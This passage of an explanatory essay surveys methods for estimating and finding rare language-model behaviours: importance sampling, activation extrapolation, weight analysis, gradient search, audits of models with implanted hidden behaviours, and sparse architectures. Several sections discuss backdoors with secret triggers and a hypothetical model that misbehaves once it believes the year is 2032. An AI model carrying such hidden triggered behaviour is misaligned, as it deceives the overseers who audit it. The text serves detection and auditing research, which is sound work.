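Each of the three words is 500 times as likely as it should be, so every case has a weight of 1/500³, or 8 × 10⁻⁹. In 800 texts she would see about 100 cases, and 100 × 8 × 10⁻⁹ / 800 gives the correct answer of 10⁻⁹, with a typical error of about 9%. Plain sampling would need more than 100 billion texts to be as precise.

The method works this well only if q covers all the ways the event can happen. If a second set of three words, equally rare, also triggers the misbehaviour, the true probability is two in a billion. But q doesn't make the second set more common, so the researcher would almost certainly still estimate one in a billion. The estimate is right on average only because a run that included the second set could return a figure as high as 0.01.

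*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests two ways of choosing q automatically. Both use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the rare output's score. One method treats each position separately and makes tokens more common there if they tend to raise that score. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high score. The random walk can therefore find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

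Importance sampling still has to find an input that causes the event. Activation extrapolation does not need one. It runs the model on ordinary samples, fits a distribution to the activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce the event. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each sample's final activation vector into two parts, a and b, and combines every a with every b, so n samples give n² artificial activation vectors.

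For example, suppose the event requires a and b both to be large. In 1,000 samples, a is large ten times and b is large ten times, but never in the same sample. Among the million combinations, both are large in 100, so the estimate is one in 10,000 even though the event never happened in the samples.

This calculation assumes that a and b are independent. Wu and Hilton choose the two parts to be uncorrelated, but rare events can be almost uncorrelated and still never occur together. If a and b are each large 1% of the time but never at the same time, their correlation is only about −0.01, yet the true probability that both are large is zero. Superposition is more likely among features that seldom occur together, so such false alarms could be common in a network that relies on it.

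### How well the estimates did

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, such as random English words or Python tokens, in which each token was independent of the others. For each model and distribution they picked 256 output tokens that the model ranked first on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true frequencies with about 4.3 billion samples, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. (Even 4.3 billion samples would contain a one-in-a-billion event only about four times, so the rarest "true" frequencies are rough.)

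The error score was p/q̂ − ln(p/q̂) − 1, where p is the true probability and q̂ is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4, which makes sense when overlooking something is the greater danger. Before scoring, the researchers fitted a simple correction to each method's estimates, partly because many estimates were exactly zero.

Both importance sampling methods outperformed the one that recombines activations, which outperformed plain sampling. A simpler form of extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, barely improved on plain sampling. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that treats positions separately worked better on the smaller models and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.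 Results also varied a good deal between input distributions.

These are very small models, and the events are single tokens, which a developer could simply block. Real text also doesn't consist of independent tokens. The experiment does show that a researcher can estimate how often an event occurs even when it is far too rare to appear in the samples she can draw, provided she can specify the event exactly.

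Importance sampling did best here, but it can fail completely when the trigger is hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but we can easily estimate each hash's probability as about 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a more worrying case, in which a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, a tester would need to write documents that convince the model they are from 2032, and it might notice inconsistencies. With a good estimation method, she could instead randomise the details she can't predict, such as the president's name, as long as some of the possible documents would be convincing. If three neurons each check one detail, an algorithm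 might detect from the weights that all three together would cause the behaviour, and estimate how often that happens, without producing such a document. Hilton hopes future methods will do this, but the ones he and Wu tested use only the last layer's activations.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related method for estimating how likely a model is to give a rare harmful answer to a given query. The method alters the model's activations to create a similar but less safe version, samples answers from that version and reweights them. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the unaltered model would include no harmful one about 95% of the time. But the tester has to supply the query, so the method does not help her find which inputs to worry about.

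### Calculating a network's behaviour without running it

For some simple networks, one can calculate probabilities directly from the weights, without sampling. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of independent, normally distributed inputs, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If its weight vector has length 2, the sum is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2, so the chance that it exceeds 10 is about one in 3.5 million.

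After a ReLU, the neuron's activation no longer follows a normal distribution, and the error grows as later layers combine such activations. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) correct for this with cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones describe how the distribution differs from a normal one. Their algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and calculates how each layer changes them, up to a chosen order.

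They applied this to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks of neurons without attention, with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling did for the same amount of computation. With four layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the algorithms did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The researchers also proved that, at any fixed depth, their method beats sampling if the random network is wide enough, but the proof covers only polynomial activation functions.

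The advantage was especially large for rare events. In a test with a computing budget of 5,695 samples, the method's relative error was below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which plain sampling would usually have missed entirely. The method kept beating every alternative tested until the probability was nearly 100 times lower.

These guarantees hold for networks at initialization, before training has changed their random weights. A network learns a rare behaviour by moving away from randomness, so a method that relies on random weights could miss it. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part, selected because it lowers the loss, plus a random part. They think finding the structured part will probably require access to the training history. They would also have to handle text, which has no formula like the one for normally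 distributed inputs.

Some structure might be impossible to find from the weights alone. One example is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model so that it appears only in response to a secret trigger. Hilton notes that an algorithm may have no efficient way to tell whether a network contains a backdoor, and might need "advice" that points it out. If an estimate depends on such advice, a low probability is reassuring only to the extent that the advice is complete.

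### Reading the weights of an attention head

A trained network's weights are the same whether a tide table turns up once in ten texts or once in a million, so researchers can study rare behaviour by examining the weights directly. In their study of copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues used this to check every token in the vocabulary instead of waiting for each to appear. Researchers can do the same with features if they know the features' directions.

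An attention head gets its queries and keys by multiplying the residual stream by two matrices, W_Q and W_K. If a feature with direction f is present at the attending position and a feature with direction g is present at a position it could attend to, the pair adds an amount proportional to (W_Q f)·(W_K g) to the attention score. A researcher can calculate this product for any pair of features, including pairs that have never occurred together.

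She can also compare two features in the head's key space by projecting both through W_K and measuring the angle between the results. In this made-up example, the stream has three dimensions and the keys have two.

| Feature | Direction in the stream | Key after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Person's name | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Column heading | (0, 1, 0) | (0.9, 0) |
| Question mark | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |

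All three features are at right angles in the residual stream, but names and headings have keys in the same direction. A query that matches names will therefore give headings nearly as high a score. If a text has headings but no names, the head may well attend to the headings, so the researcher would have a reason to test the head on tables even before seeing one.

Luger and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the answer-selection and line-width heads, using a dictionary of 10 million features. But they started with features from behaviours they already knew. To look for unknown behaviour in one head, a researcher would have to consider up to 100 trillion pairs of features, and could still miss a pair because the dictionary had no direction for a rare feature. Even a complete list of pairs would not show which positions the head attends to most, because that depends on how their scores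 compare.

### Connections that mean nothing

Many of the strongest connections between features may also be accidents of superposition, which researchers call interference weights. Suppose a later neuron responds to the direction for Hebrew script, and the direction for DNA sequences has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the Hebrew direction. The neuron has a connection of 0.3 from DNA, relative to 1 from Hebrew, although DNA has nothing to do with its function. If a third feature has a useful connection of 0.2, sorting by size will rank the accidental connection above the useful one.

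Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, argue that superposed features force the weights between them into superposition too. In early experiments that they call tentative, they found toy models in which useful and accidental weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them. For a simpler model, it helped to compare two versions trained from different random starts, because only the useful weights agreed.

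They also trained a model on two sets of 100 features that never occurred together. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within them, and some had very large negative values. One would expect this of features that never occur together, but it complicates a search for rare behaviour, because the researcher would be looking for strong connections between things that seldom occur together.

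*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Writing out every connection between the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs gives about 331 million weights. The largest direct connection from the token "IN", which appears near the end of "ACETYLCHOLINE", favours "utions" as the next token. In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection can only make the model's predictions worse.

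The researchers measured each weight's effect on the model's predictions over about 537 million tokens. Ranking the weights by this effect instead of by size moved "utions" down the list and moved sensible continuations in capital letters up. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1.

This filter makes the weights easier to read, but it relies again on the averages the researcher was trying to avoid. Average loss could rise by only 0.01 nats even if the filter removed 200 connections that each reduce loss by 5 nats on one token in 100,000. She could separately record each connection's largest effect, but only on texts in her sample. If two features are never active together in those texts, the connection between them has no measured effect.

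Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when judging whether a model is aligned, because training did not select for them, but they say this claim needs serious scrutiny. This is reasonable if the worry is that training produced a hidden skill, but a guarantee about every possible input has to cover interference too.

### Searching for an input that produces a chosen output

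A researcher can use the weights to guide a search instead of reading them directly. She starts with a random text and a score to maximise, such as the model's score for a line break. The gradient at one position suggests which replacement tokens would raise the score. She tries some, keeps a good one and moves to another position. Wu and Hilton adapted this kind of search for their random walk. It can reach inputs that would take an impractically large sample to find.

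The search requires a target, so a researcher can look for inputs on which the name-copying head raises the score of line breaks only if she has already thought that it might handle them. She could choose a broader target, such as any large output from the head that doesn't raise the score of a name, and this might well lead her to tables. But the search would also favour inputs that cause interference, which is easy to produce with strange inputs. She would still need a natural example to tell a learned function from an accident.

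The target for a whole model can also be quite broad. Wu and Hilton suggest asking a second language model whether code written by the first contains a bug, and treating "yes" as the event. The tester doesn't have to list the bugs in advance, but she does have to think of checking for bugs, and the second model has to be able to detect them.

Researchers can test an investigation method by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and checking whether an investigator who hasn't been told about it finds it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours and an automated investigator that can use different tools. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only query it. The most effective ones used other language models to write varied prompts. Some tools performed well on their own but did not improve the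 investigator's results, so an interpretability tool's score in isolation may be a poor guide to how much it helps in an audit.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that further training a limited number of a model's parameters brought out the hidden behaviour in all seven models tested from this benchmark. The researchers selected these seven by screening 13 models against criteria they had registered in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to triggering prompts, and clearly more often than the ordinary model Qwen3-14B.

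Seven successes are a small sample, compatible at the usual 95% level with a true success rate as low as about 65%. The screening gave a clean test but excluded models that showed their behaviour only occasionally, which are more like the case of rare behaviour. A hidden behaviour is also not necessarily rare, since a model may conceal something it does whenever the right subject comes up. The 100% figure is therefore not a detection rate for behaviour that occurs on one input in 100,000.

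Planted behaviour may also differ from behaviour that a model picks up in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers implant these behaviours with narrow additional training, that results can depend heavily on how they do it, and that it is unclear whether a tool's success carries over to naturally occurring behaviour. *AuditBench*, for example, found that behaviours implanted with synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those implanted with demonstrations. A useful next test would be to plant a behaviour with a known frequency, lower that frequency step by step, and record the point at which each method stops finding the behaviour.

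### Networks with less sharing

If shared components are hard to study, one could try to build networks that share less. A mixture-of-experts model does this to some extent. It has several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them process each input. Features handled by different experts do not interfere inside those experts, so features that seldom occur together can have separate space.

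*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) compares toy models that had to store 100 features in a total of 20 dimensions. One was an ordinary network, and the others divided the dimensions among four, ten or twenty experts. Models with more experts stored fewer features per dimension, and so showed less superposition.

Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models could be more interpretable without performing worse, but in their own comparison the ordinary network had the lower loss at every level of sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

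Using experts also doesn't guarantee features free of superposition. In another test, the researchers trained 100 models with ten experts each, using standard random initialization. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 did not represent even one feature without superposition. The researchers describe a design that would avoid superposition entirely by giving every possible set of active features its own expert, but with 100 features and up to five active at once, it would need about 75 million experts.

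These models only store and reconstruct synthetic features, so the results may not carry over to language models. A mixture of experts could also move the sampling problem to the router. If the router sends only tide tables to one expert, that expert may be easy to understand, but a researcher who samples ordinary text might not see it used. She would still know that the expert exists and that she hasn't explained it, whereas she might not know that a frequently active attention head has a second, rarely used function.

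Another approach is to force most of a transformer's weights to zero during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared such models with ordinary ones with a similar pretraining loss. The researchers removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its performance on a set of simple tasks. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the weight-sparse models. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

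*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights seemed to have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models. The zero weights may be even more useful for studying rare behaviour. A zero connection between two neurons transmits nothing on any input, so a researcher can rule out that direct route without running the model on any text, although the neurons may still influence each other through other routes.

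The comparison at equal loss leaves out the resources needed to reach that loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* claims only that the sparse models retain some ability to model language, which is modest compared with what current models can do. The researchers also chose the tasks used to find the circuits, and a weight can play different roles in different circuits, so explaining its role in closing brackets does not show that it has no role when the model processes a tide table.

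Researchers can also connect a weight-sparse model to an existing ordinary one. The 2025 method trains the sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that convert between the two models' activations. It also trains paths that mix sparse and ordinary layers to perform well on pretraining text. This could make an existing model easier to study, but a sparse copy can score well on average and still lack the original's rare behaviours.

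### Can one put a limit on what an explanation leaves out?

Researchers would not need to find every rare function if they could prove that the unexplained parts of a network could never matter much. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes working towards such proofs with renormalisation, a set of methods from physics for describing a system at a coarser resolution. Physicists can describe how water flows without following each molecule because the molecular details affect the flow only in limited ways.

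For a neural network, the researcher would choose something to protect, such as a measure of deceptive behaviour, and divide the network's features into relevant and irrelevant ones. The guarantee would be that, with the relevant features held fixed, no change to the irrelevant ones can alter the measure by more than a stated amount ε. Greenspan and colleagues call this property separation of scales.

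Greenspan and colleagues propose this guarantee but have not proved it for trained language models. Physicists can prove separation of scales in many idealised systems and have experimental evidence for it in others. The idea that neural networks have a suitable hierarchy of features is a conjecture, with some support from measurements in which a few directions account for most of the variation. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous results first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and leave open which methods from physics will carry over.

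If an output is a weighted sum of activations, the discarded part of the activations never has a length above 2, and the output's weights on that part have a length of 0.01, then the discarded part can change the output by at most 0.02. This bound covers every input that respects the length limit, including inputs nobody has sampled. But if four later layers could each magnify a change tenfold, the bound would rise to 200, which is too loose to be useful. A practical proof would have to show that such magnification doesn't happen.

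What the researcher discards matters just as much. Many methods keep the directions along which activations vary most, and Greenspan and colleagues mention low-variance directions as candidates for the irrelevant part. A rare feature adds so little to the variance that it could easily be discarded, even if it is strong whenever it appears. To cover rare behaviour, the researcher would have to rank directions by their largest possible effect rather than by how much they usually vary.

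Greenspan and colleagues also distinguish a strict bound from a probabilistic one, which they think is more realistic. A probabilistic bound might say that the irrelevant features have little influence on all but one input in a million. That would be much stronger than a high average score, but the exception could still be the input that matters. They suggest checking a proposed separation by changing the supposedly irrelevant directions and measuring the effect on the protected behaviour. This could quickly refute a bad separation, but it can cover only a finite number of changes, so the proof would have to cover the rest.
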